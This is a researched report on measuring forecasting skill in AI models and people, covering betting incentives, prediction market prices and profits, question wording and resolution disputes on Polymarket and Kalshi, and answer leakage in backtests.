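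In the control runs, the predictors were told only to predict as many results correctly as possible. In the betting runs, each predictor started with a million coins and had to stake between 1 and 100,000 on every prediction. A correct prediction won the amount staked and a wrong one lost it. The questions came in four rounds of 25, and the predictors saw the results of each round before the next. Each predictor completed three runs of each kind, for a total of nine runs and 5,400 predictions per condition.

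The models were right 81.5% of the time when they bet and 79.1% when they did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

| Round | Without bets | With bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 75.3% |
| 2 | 74.7% | 79.1% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.2% |

The betting models started out worse but improved faster, gaining 12.0 percentage points between the first and last rounds, compared with 2.9 in the control runs (p = 0.011). The pattern they had to learn was quite simple. Four of the answering models were right at least 90% of the time, and the other two were right 22% and 38% of the time. Always predicting that the four would be right and the two wrong would have scored 86%, better than the average in either condition. The betting models moved towards this rule, predicting success for the two weak models about 30% of the time, compared with 48% in the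 control runs.

Forecasters rarely get feedback this quickly. A bot that forecasts an election or next quarter's inflation may wait months to learn the answer, and the next question will be about something else. The first round therefore most resembles a real contest, and the models that bet did worse in that round.

The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of stakes on the models. The betting prompt described the model as an expert gambler, while the control prompt described it as a careful forecaster. The betting models also had to choose how much to bet on each prediction and received a running balance. Any of these differences could have changed the results. Todasco, who ran the tests by hand through web pages, calls the study a pilot and does not conclude that invented money makes models smarter.

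Todasco considers the bets more useful as a signal of confidence. Of the 170 bets of at least 40,000 coins, 168 were right, while bets of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time. However, forecasters in a contest already give probabilities, which carry the same information and can be scored. Even-money bets are also a poor measure of confidence. A model that wants as many coins as possible should bet the maximum, if its balance allows, on anything it considers more likely than not, so it could place the same bet at 60% confidence as at 95%. Todasco recommends that future studies use the Brier or log score instead.

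The experiment did not test event forecasting. Every question already had an answer that a short program could check, and the predictors did not need to search for news or judge how a situation might develop. They also answered yes or no instead of giving probabilities, so the experiment has no Brier scores to compare with those of a bot or a Pro.

Other evidence suggests that the wording of a prompt matters less for real forecasts. *Automated Oracle*, a newsletter post on AI forecasting, uses the phrase "prompting barely matters" to summarise a 2025 experiment in which Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock and Mellers tried 38 prompts on four leading models and 100 yes/no questions. Instructions about invented money may be an exception. Metaculus could easily test this by entering a second copy of each of its own bots, with a sentence about stakes added to the prompt, and comparing the pairs on the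 same live questions.

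## Can market prices and trading profits measure forecasting skill?

A contest organiser may be able to use a prediction market's price as a ready-made forecast for entrants to beat, and a trader's profit as a score. How far the organiser can trust either measure depends on how traders arrive at the price.

### How a price forms

On Kalshi and Polymarket, traders post the prices at which they will buy or sell $1 contracts in a public order book, and a trade takes place when one trader accepts another's offer. In effect, the exchange pairs someone who pays 60 cents for Yes with someone who pays 40 cents for No, and the winner collects the dollar. If the highest bid is 58 cents and the lowest asking price is 62 cents, observers usually take the midpoint, 60 cents, as a market probability of 60%. If nobody wants the other side, there is no trade, and the last trade price may be days old.

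Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, described a market that needs no trader on the other side. The organiser posts a starting probability, and anyone can replace it with their own at any time. Each trader receives the log score of their new probability minus the log score of the one they replaced. Someone who moves the probability from $p$ to $r$ therefore receives

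$$b \ln\frac{r}{p} \;\text{ if the event happens, and }\; b \ln\frac{1-r}{1-p} \;\text{ if it does not,}$$

where $b$ is a sum of money that the organiser chooses. Suppose $b$ is $100, the market stands at 60%, and a trader believes 80%. The table shows three moves they could make.

| New probability | If the event happens | If it does not | Average, for someone who believes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
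| 75% | +$22.31 | −$47.00 | +$8.45 |
| 80% | +$28.77 | −$69.31 | +$9.15 |
| 90% | +$40.55 | −$138.63 | +$4.71 |

Moving to 80% is best because the log score is proper and the trader cannot change the score they are replacing. The move is equivalent to buying 98 Yes contracts for $69.31. The trader pays about 71 cents per contract on average because the price climbs from 60 to 80 cents as they buy. They stop when the next contract would cost more than they think it is worth.

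The total the organiser pays does not grow with the number of traders. The organiser pays each trader their score minus the previous trader's score, so the intermediate scores cancel, leaving only the difference between the scores of the last probability and the first. If $b$ is $100 and the starting probability is 50%, the organiser pays at most $69. Hanson (2003) points out in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that the rule acts as a simple scoring rule when trading is thin and as an automated market maker when it is heavy.

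Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call this rule the theoretical foundation of Polymarket. But Polymarket and Kalshi run order books, which don't give traders the same reason to reveal their beliefs. A trader who believes an event is 80% likely can bid 61 cents and wait for someone to sell.

### When is a price a probability?

Risk-neutral traders care only about their average winnings, so if they value a $100 contract at $60, they must expect it to pay out 60% of the time (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019, *Are markets more accurate than polls?*). But traders disagree, and the price only marks the point where buyers and sellers balance.

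A market price can differ from traders' average belief. If 100 risk-neutral traders each stake $100 when a Yes contract is priced at 60 cents, the market balances when 60 of them think Yes is more than 60% likely and 40 think it is less likely. The 60 optimists spend $6,000 on 10,000 Yes contracts, and the 40 pessimists spend $4,000 on 10,000 No contracts. This holds whether the optimists believe 61% or 99%, and whether the pessimists believe 59% or 1%, so the average belief could be anywhere from 37% to 83%. The economist Charles Manski warned about this problem, though *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* cites a reply by Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz that the gap between price and average belief is typically small.

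### What bends prices

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, by Nam Anh Le, has the most data on how prices behave, with 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le fitted curves showing how often events happened at each price, by subject and by time left. On Kalshi, prices in the last hour were about right on average. More than a month out, they were too close to 50 cents. A 70-cent contract paid out about 75% of the time, and long shots were too expensive.

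The bias varies a lot by subject. By Le's curves, a 70-cent political contract on Kalshi with between a week and a month to run had about an 82% chance of paying out, and a 10-cent contract had less than a 2% chance. Sports prices a few days ahead were nearly right. Weather prices in the last hour erred the other way, and a 70-cent contract had about a 64% chance of paying out. The political bias also appeared on Polymarket, though it was weaker. Many political contracts depend on the same few elections, so the number of trades makes this evidence look stronger than it is. If the bias persists, an entrant could beat political prices by moving them away from 50%, without knowing anything about politics.

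Some of the overpricing of long shots comes from interest rates rather than traders' beliefs. If money earns 4% a year elsewhere, a trader who is certain of an event a year away will pay no more than about 96 cents for a $1 contract on it, which leaves the contract against it at around 4 cents. This matters for distant, near-certain events, but it can't explain most of the gap that Le found. Over six months, it lowers the price of a contract worth 75 cents by only a cent and a half.

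Thin trading can also make market prices less accurate, though the evidence is mixed. An article in the magazine Asterisk (2026), whose author runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, describes Kalshi's early COVID-19 markets, which averaged $8,000 in trading. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December 2021, and they did. One miss is weak evidence, and in the article's wider analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket, higher volume went with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. The author suspects that many of the busiest short markets attract less informed traders, or a few people betting thousands of dollars each.

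A single trader can hold a large part of a market. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports that a French trader known as Théo had $42 million in bets on a Republican win in 2024, and at one point held more than 20% of the Yes contracts on Donald Trump. The largest holder of contracts on Kamala Harris had 7%. Trump won, but one outcome isn't enough to tell whether Théo distorted the price or corrected it. Dana and colleagues cite research in which attempts to manipulate markets usually failed, because a wrong price gives other traders a reason to bet against it.

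Clinton and Huang (2025) looked for signs of such distortion in more than 2,500 political markets during the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. If prices respond to news, identical contracts on different exchanges should move together, but these contracts often had different prices, and their daily price changes were largely unrelated. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a jump on one day tended to reverse the next.

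The study's accuracy figures got more attention. As quoted in Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets*, 93% of markets on PredictIt, a smaller exchange, did better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. A Kalshi spokesman told DL News that calibration was the true measure. Calibration alone is too lenient a test, but the percentages are also a poor way to rank the exchanges, because they depend on which contracts each one listed, and a safe state is much easier to call than an exact margin of victory. Clinton replied that the inconsistent prices were the real finding.

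*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about the same election. Kalshi had better Brier scores than every poll-based model in the national, state and Senate races, although it was less accurate in markets with little trading. Prices that are noisy from day to day can still be more accurate than poll-based forecasts. But state results tend to move together, so this evidence is close to a single observation, and there were exceptions. Someone betting according to the FiveThirtyEight model on control of the House would have earned 32 cents per dollar against Kalshi.

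### Trading against simply asking

Polls of voters are a weak benchmark for a market because they don't ask for forecasts. The Good Judgment Project provided a harder test. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, reports an experiment with more than 2,400 people and 261 events over two seasons. The experiment randomly assigned people either to trade in an order-book market, where they were ranked by earnings, or to state probabilities, alone or in teams, where they were ranked by Brier score.

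Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the stated probabilities. But the teams' forecasts beat the market once the researchers combined them with a statistical method that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for miscalibration. The teams' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the researchers had removed the superforecasters from both sides, so the result concerns a broad crowd of volunteers.

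Dana and colleagues compared market prices with stated beliefs from the same people. They asked 535 volunteers whom the project had assigned to a market to state the probability they believed each time they placed an order. Across 113 geopolitical questions, the market price had a Brier score of 0.227 on the original 0 to 2 scale, while the plain average of stated beliefs scored 0.283. Keeping only the most recent fifth of the beliefs improved this to 0.249, and weighting people by past accuracy improved it to 0.217. Finally, the researchers pushed the combined forecast away from 50%, turning 70% into 84%, for example, which brought the score to 0.210. They had chosen the settings using earlier data, not these questions.

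The difference between 0.210 and 0.227 was not significant (p = 0.15). But averaging the prices with the stated beliefs was significantly better than using prices alone (p = 0.004), so the traders had information that was not reflected in prices.

Markets do better when each person has different relevant information. In a laboratory experiment by Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019), participants knew different parts of the information needed to calculate an asset's exact value, and order-book prices clearly beat every other method tested for combining what they knew. Geopolitical questions are rarely like that, because most of the relevant information is public and forecasters differ mainly in how well they weigh it.

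### Why equal forecasters earn different profits

Dana and colleagues found that traders who stated more accurate beliefs also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.55. Profit is therefore informative about forecasting skill, but it shares only about 30% of its variation with the accuracy of stated beliefs.

Bet size alone can give two equally good forecasters very different trading results. Suppose two bots each start with $10,000 and face 100 contracts, one after another, all priced at 60 cents. Both correctly give each event a 70% chance, so their Brier scores are identical, and 70 of the events happen. One bot stakes 5% of its money each time and finishes with about $21,300. The other stakes 50% each time and finishes with about $5,200.

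Profits also depend on timing, since a trader who buys at 60 cents and sells at 75 makes a profit whether or not the event happens. A forecaster who thinks every price is right has no reason to trade, so they earn nothing however accurate they are.

### Six models with $10,000 each

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models real accounts on Kalshi and let them trade from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its own positions and its recent results, and could search the web before trading. All the models could trade the same 29 series of markets, with no more than 15% of an account in any one market. From 9 February, the models also traded on Polymarket, where they could choose any market on the exchange.

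| Model | Return on Kalshi | Settled Kalshi bets won | Return on Polymarket | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% | −0.09% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 51.9% | −1.85% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% | −0.42% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% | −2.68% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% | −1.81% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0 |

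Zhang and colleagues conclude that accurate first predictions were the main driver of success, but GLM-4.7, the model that lost least on Kalshi, came fourth in the share of settled bets it won. That share is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, since a trader who buys at 20 cents profits by winning 30% of the time. GLM-4.7 probably did well because it risked little; its largest gain on a settled bet was $18.

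The end date also affected the results. The Grok 4.20 test version was up 15.5% on 6 February, then lost 9% in a few hours on 11 February when several related bets settled against it at the same time. It still led on 14 February and finished second in March.

The model that never traded had the best return on Polymarket. The average loss there was 1.1%, which Zhang and colleagues contrast with 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks. The Kalshi figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. The Kalshi accounts were down 13.8% on average by 14 February and about 24% at the end, so they lost roughly 12% of their remaining value after that date. Even a 12% loss is much larger than the one on Polymarket, but the models could choose their own markets there, and some hardly traded.

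The Kalshi test was also narrower than its list of subjects suggests. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled bets were on the weather, so it mostly compared how well the models forecast temperatures and snowfall. Trading costs also make the results harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues note that the gap between buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents, which a trader pays when they buy and then sell before settlement, and the models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early. An account that traded at random would have shown how much of the losses came from trading costs.

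### The World Cup against the bookmakers

The 2026 football World Cup allowed a cleaner comparison, because every entrant faced the same 104 matches and the bookmakers' odds were a strong benchmark. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, asked four models to estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss about 24 hours before each match. Each model could also bet up to $100 of virtual money at real odds. The Brier scores below add up the squared errors for all three outcomes.

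| Entrant | Brier score | Bets | Total staked | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting odds | 0.469 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 73 | $1,519 | −18.1% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.471 | 104 | $6,305 | +10.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.473 | 55 | $1,471 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | 103 | $8,660 | +3.7% |
| $100 on every favourite | – | 104 | $10,400 | +10.0% |

All four models picked the same result in 92% of the matches. Claude had a slightly better Brier score than the other three but was the only one to lose money. It cited the odds in every forecast but placed 58% of its bets against the favourite, and those bets lost 24%.

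A trader should bet where their own probability exceeds the price, even though doing so looks like poor judgement here. The models' probabilities correlated so closely with the odds (0.97 to 0.99) that the remaining differences were probably mostly noise. A model that bets on noise pays the bookmaker's margin of about 5% with no edge to offset it. Favourites also won more often than their odds implied in this tournament, which hurt anyone who backed underdogs, so the same strategy might have finished first in another year.

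*WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same tournament, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models earned points for seven predictions per match, such as the result and the number of goals. Claude came first, but when the researchers randomly resampled the matches, it stayed first only 54% of the time. It came last by profit in the other test. The six models predicted 63.9% of match results correctly, compared with 64.4% for always backing the favourite.

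Mispriced odds are hard to find in top-level football, so failing to beat the odds there does not show that a model forecasts badly. But both tests show that small differences in profit over a hundred matches are weak evidence of which model is better.

### What large winnings prove

Developers have reported far better results than these. Astral Codex Ten describes meeting the founder who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi, and another who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. The author believed both. Losing traders seldom come forward, which is a much bigger problem for the 25% claim than for the $2 million one.

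Someone with no skill can put $100 into a fairly priced 80-cent contract and have an 80% chance of ending up with $125. If a hundred developers did this, about eighty could truthfully report a 25% gain. Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies the money about 57,000 times. If prices are fair, no betting strategy has more than about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that. There are not tens of thousands of AI forecasting start-ups, so luck alone is a poor explanation for that gain.

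But that profit need not come from estimating probabilities better than a good human forecaster. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI systems profit partly from speed and diligence. A person may spend hours finding a mispriced market and working out what to bet, then be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The founder did not expect to repeat the feat, because his AI had already made the easiest profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Profit therefore depends on how many mistakes other traders leave, and an equally skilled bot that starts a year later may earn much less.

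Unlike an ordinary accuracy score, however, profit does not reward copying the market price. A forecaster who copies it gets the market's Brier score without knowing anything, but earns no profit. Zhang and colleagues argue that buying at 20 cents and being right shows an edge where the crowd was wrong, while buying at 99 cents shows almost nothing. One such win could be luck, but a long run of them at small, similar stakes would be good evidence of skill.

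An organiser can score each forecast on its improvement over the market price, which keeps this advantage without letting bet size decide the result. Hanson's rule already pays traders this way, giving each one the gain in log score over the probability they replaced. But it still rewards speed. If two traders both believe the probability is 80% and the market stands at 60%, the first to move it to 80% expects to earn $9.15, and the other has nothing left to correct.

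## How should questions be chosen, worded and resolved?

Brier scores and trading profits both depend on someone declaring what happened. This is usually easy, but when it isn't, the result depends on how the organiser worded the question and who interprets the wording. The mix of questions also affects the results, because bots and people are good at different kinds of questions.

### A sale disclosed one day late

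In spring 2026, traders on Polymarket bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), Strategy sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on 1 June.

Polymarket leaves such cases to UMA, a separate cryptocurrency project. As Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, a participant proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody posts an equal bond to challenge it within a set period, the answer stands. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, explains that a first challenge usually restarts the process with a new proposal. A second challenge sends the question to a vote of people who hold UMA's tokens. Votes count in proportion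 to the tokens staked, and an answer needs 65% to pass.

Traders challenged two successive proposals to resolve the Strategy market as No, arguing that the filing proved Strategy had sold before the deadline. The other side replied that nobody could have confirmed the sale by then. On 1 June, Polymarket added a note to the market's page: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Two days later, 98.6% of the voting power backed No.

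One trader claimed to have lost $500,000 after betting heavily on Yes on 1 June, when Polymarket was still accepting trades. By July two traders had sued, according to Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026).

The dispute was over whether the sale or its confirmation had to come before the deadline. One extra sentence in the criteria, such as "a sale by 31 May counts if the company discloses it by 30 June", would have settled it. Analysts at Galaxy Research, quoted by The Block, recommended that platforms finalize the criteria when a market opens.

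### Who decides

Kalshi's own staff decide how its questions resolve. In February 2026 they had to rule on whether the rapper Cardi B had performed in the Super Bowl halftime show. She danced on stage, but Kalshi's rules did not count dancing in the background as a performance, and it was unclear whether she was singing along. Cohen (2026) reports in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo* that Kalshi declared the case ambiguous and paid out at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Polymarket settled the same event as Yes, at the full $1.

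A forecaster who had said 90% was therefore right on one platform and mostly wrong on the other. Paying out at the last price also changes what traders should predict. If a contest scored forecasts against an outcome of 0.26, a forecast matching the crowd's opinion of 26% would get the best possible Brier score.

Metaculus administrators apply the written criteria themselves and can annul a question, which removes it from everyone's score. Metaculus left annulled questions out of its spring 2026 comparison between Pros and bots. Annulment is a fair solution when a question is badly written, and it is easier for Metaculus than for a market, where traders have already paid one another. But it can also leave surprising events unscored. If a government shutdown stops a statistical agency from publishing the figure that a question depends on, a forecaster who predicted the shutdown gets no credit.

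### Forecasting the judge

A proper scoring rule rewards an honest forecast of the recorded outcome, which may differ from what happened. Let $e$ be the probability that the event happens, $a$ the probability that the judge says Yes if it does, and $b$ the probability that the judge says Yes if it does not. The best report is

$$ea + (1-e)b.$$

After Strategy's filing, $e$ was 1. A forecaster who gave the token holders a 40% chance of accepting the filing should have forecast 40%, even though they were certain that Strategy had sold.

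The gap between the event and the ruling can be even larger when the criteria use everyday words. A market on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025 drew more than $200 million in trading. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and the token holders eventually ruled No. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that they had to choose between following their own earlier ruling on a similar jacket and following news organisations that had begun to call his outfit a suit. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that a market on an Iran peace deal was in dispute in June 2026 because an interim agreement might not meet the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace.

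UMA's voters also have to predict how the others will vote, because those on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners. Normally the true answer is the obvious one to agree on. In March 2025, however, holders of Yes contracts pushed for a ruling that Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States, though it had not. According to Astral Codex Ten, a Polymarket employee recommended No with two minutes of voting left, saw that it was too late, and switched the recommendation to Yes, which won with 99% of the vote. Astral Codex Ten describes this as the only case in which the system broke down rather than struggled with ambiguous rules.

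A few token holders can decide a vote. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, reports that the five largest accounts controlled 45.6% of the votes and the thirteen largest controlled more than 65%.

Wrong resolutions also distort comparisons between AI systems and humans, because they can penalise the side that was closer to the truth. Suppose the bot team gives an event 99%, the Pros give it 97%, and it happens. The bots should gain 2 points on the head-to-head score, but if the judge wrongly records No, they lose 110. Over 99 questions, that one mistake lowers the bots' average by 1.1 points, almost as much as the Pros' 1.25-point lead in spring 2026.

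### Entrants who can change the answer

Some people can change the outcome of a question, or the report that decides it. Polymarket ran a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, with criteria that relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group. Hours before the deadline, the map falsely showed the town as captured. Polymarket resolved the market as Yes, and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the edit unapproved and dismissed a staff member. In another case, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended a call with investors by reading out words that traders had bet he would or would not say.

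Such stories are weak evidence of how often this happens. Astral Codex Ten points out that Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand, so a few will go wrong, and some accusations will be false. When the White House press secretary ended a briefing just short of the 65 minutes that traders expected, many people suspected insider trading. But the market was so small that she could have won only about $4,000.

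Cheating can earn much less in a forecasting tournament than in a large market. Suppose the winning bot in spring 2026 had given 99.9% to an event that everyone else put at 5%, and its developer had then made the event happen. This would have added about 300 points to the bot's total of 5,442 and, under Metaculus' squared formula, less than $1,000 to its prize.

ForecastBench takes some of its questions from Polymarket, so anyone who manipulates a market there for profit also distorts the scores of forecasters who never traded in it. Entrants may also work for the organisations they are forecasting. One spring question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Some OpenAI employees would have known the answer, and a few could have decided it. An organiser can bar entrants from questions about their own employers.

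### How often resolution fails

Disputes are rare. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 challenges to 159,447 proposed answers on Polymarket up to the end of November 2025, or 1%. Most disputes that reach a vote are also fairly harmless. Of the 3,323 UMA votes that Liu and colleagues classified, 54% ended with a ruling that it was too early to answer.

But some disputed markets are very large. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, put the trading volume in disputed events at $972 million. Liu and colleagues estimate that in 24 of 3,029 challenged markets, the potential gain from a false result exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. This is a worst-case estimate because they counted all the money at stake in the market as the gain, and an attacker would seldom hold one whole side.

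Question creators also change the rules while a market is open. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications among 185,550 questions, most of them published before anyone had proposed an answer. People who forecast before a clarification may have been answering a slightly different question from those who forecast after it.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions. This isn't directly comparable with Polymarket's 1%, because many bad questions on Polymarket never attract a challenger willing to post a bond.

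Bosse and colleagues, who work at the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, tested whether language models could do better. Their system drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. Other AI agents then checked whether each question was clear, worth asking and possible to resolve automatically, and 1,499 passed. Three copies of an agent running Gemini 3 Pro later resolved the questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 breaking ties.

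An expert then checked 100 of the resolutions by hand and found that the system had resolved two questions wrongly and failed to annul two others. From this sample, the researchers estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling and that the system resolves about 5% wrongly.

The evidence is weak for their claim that the 4% is better than Metaculus' record. Their 95% interval, 1.1% to 8.4%, includes Metaculus' rate, and outside forecasters who reviewed 149 of the questions rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The result suggests that AI-written questions are about as good as human-written ones.

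The system had the most trouble confirming that something obscure had *not* happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they found no news of additions and did not search the list itself. The agents also rarely gave up on a question, and all five annulments came from Claude.

Language models are reasonably good at settling disputes too. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket questions and told them to use only information from before the vote. The best model agreed with UMA's ruling 89.6% of the time, and the worst 71.4%. These rates don't measure accuracy, though, since a model that correctly rejected the mineral deal would have counted as wrong.

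Given only the rules, the best model predicted whether a market would end in a dispute with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mostly from how events unfold, such as late or conflicting reports, and not from unclear wording. The Strategy case fits only partly, because its trouble began with a late report but a sentence about late reports would have prevented it.

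### Yes/no, multiple-choice and numeric questions

The mix of question types can decide who wins a contest. Metaculus published the bot team's scores against the Pros by question type for spring 2026 and the second quarter of 2025. The margins in the last column are rough and assume that all types are equally noisy.

| Question type | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Questions, spring 2026 | Rough 95% margin, spring 2026 |
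|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −14.8 | −2.51 | 63 | ±5 |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 | −5.02 | 9 | ±14 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 | 21 | ±8 |

Taken at face value, these scores imply that the bots would have won a contest of only yes/no and numeric questions if more than 42% of them had been numeric. The actual share was 25%. But the uncertainty ranges for all three spring margins include zero, so the bots may have no real advantage on numeric questions. Their weakness on multiple-choice questions is more believable, because they also did worst on that type in both 2025 seasons in which Metaculus used it.

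Scores on a yes/no question about a number also depend on the threshold. On the Chinese unemployment question, the official figure was 18.8% and the threshold was 18.0%, so the Pros' 6% forecast scored very badly. If Metaculus had set the threshold at 19.0%, the question would have resolved No and the Pros would probably have beaten the bots. A numeric question avoids this because the score depends on the whole forecast distribution.

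Multiple-choice questions need options that cover every outcome without overlapping. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes a Polymarket market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, in which Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the title. The market could mark only one winner as correct.

### Data series and one-off events

One example of a dataset question in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Software later reads the answer from the data source, so nobody has to interpret an ambiguous event. This lets the benchmark release 1,000 questions every two weeks. In the original design, half of these combined two other questions.

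Recurring data can supply many questions, but Bosse and colleagues argue that these tend to be trivial or highly correlated. They also point out that nobody should expect to beat the market at predicting whether a share price will pass some level, so such questions reveal little about skill. The original ForecastBench drew equally from five data sources, one of which was share prices.

The balance between the two kinds of question affects when AI systems appear to catch up with people. On ForecastBench, AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026 but did not match them overall until July. The overall score weights the two kinds equally, and a different weighting would have moved that later date.

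Questions taken from prediction markets are not necessarily about important events. Asterisk's analysis started with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and classed only 6,797 as potentially useful to anyone but the bettors.

### Why most questions are short

Organisers want results while the models they tested are still in use, which favours questions that resolve soon. FutureEval's Spring 2026 questions all resolved between January and May, and the questions in Bosse and colleagues' study resolved within about ten weeks of the bots' research. ForecastBench includes forecasts up to ten years ahead, but the ten-year ones from 2024 will not come due until 2034. Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores forecasts on it against the crowd's latest forecast, which rewards agreeing with the crowd.

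Questions with short horizons favour forecasters who expect nothing to change. In Bosse and colleagues' set, 71% of the questions resolved No, and those about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No. A bot that answered 29% to every question would have had a Brier score of 0.21 without any research, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% and 0.134 for the best model (lower is better). Metaculus' standard bot prompt already includes an instruction to put extra weight on the status quo.

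Short questions are also bad at separating forecasters who disagree about slow risks. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each month, and a forecaster thinks it is 3%. On a one-month question, this error worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0001. On a three-year question, the true probability is 52% and theirs is 67%, which worsens their expected score by 0.022, more than 200 times as much. A contest of short questions could therefore rank two forecasters as equals when one understands long-term risks much better.

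### The questions that decision-makers ask

Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench leaves out most of what Good Judgment's clients want to know. These clients ask about new situations with little data, and usually need a range of outcomes and the reasoning behind the forecast, while ForecastBench has only yes/no questions. Some of those questions, such as next month's temperature in a city, are ones clients would not hire superforecasters to answer. Developers also know which data series the questions come from and can train for them.

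The objection has merit even allowing for Good Judgment's commercial interest. Scott Alexander, who sells no forecasts, made a similar complaint about prediction markets on Astral Codex Ten. He thought the most important questions included whether the AI boom will collapse and whether building more homes will lower rents. Many such questions take years to answer, depend on a policy that may never happen, or are hard to resolve.

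Karger and colleagues favor automatic questions because they can be asked in large numbers. They note that an earlier contest between language models and people had too few questions to support firm conclusions, while their own benchmark can compare models precisely. A season of 99 carefully chosen questions left a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way on the difference between the Pros and the bots. Automatic questions can also be resolved without a vote or a lawsuit.

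AI-written questions about one-off events offer a compromise. Bosse and colleagues produced theirs in six days, on subjects from court cases to Gaza diplomacy, and stronger models scored better on them, which suggests that the questions test skill. They don't solve the problem of short horizons, and about one resolution in twenty is wrong, but checking by hand can fix those errors. The study's expert took an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question, so one person could check a 99-question season in about 21 hours.

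## How do answers leak into a test of forecasting?

Even short-term questions take weeks or months to resolve, which is too slow for a developer choosing between two prompts. Many developers therefore use backtests on past events, which give a score the same day. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) built one called FABench in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, with 287 questions set on 1 July 2026. One is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. The Office for National Statistics published the figure on 13 August, so a system tested after that date must answer using only what was public before July.

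Leakage occurs when later information reaches the forecaster. It can come through the model's training data, the questions or the search engine, and it usually makes a system look better than it is.

### Answers in the training data

A language model's training data may include reports of the event it is asked to forecast. To avoid this, careful researchers backtest a model only on events after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data supposedly end. But AI companies publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing newer. The cutoff may cover only the main training run, and data used in later training can contain newer facts.

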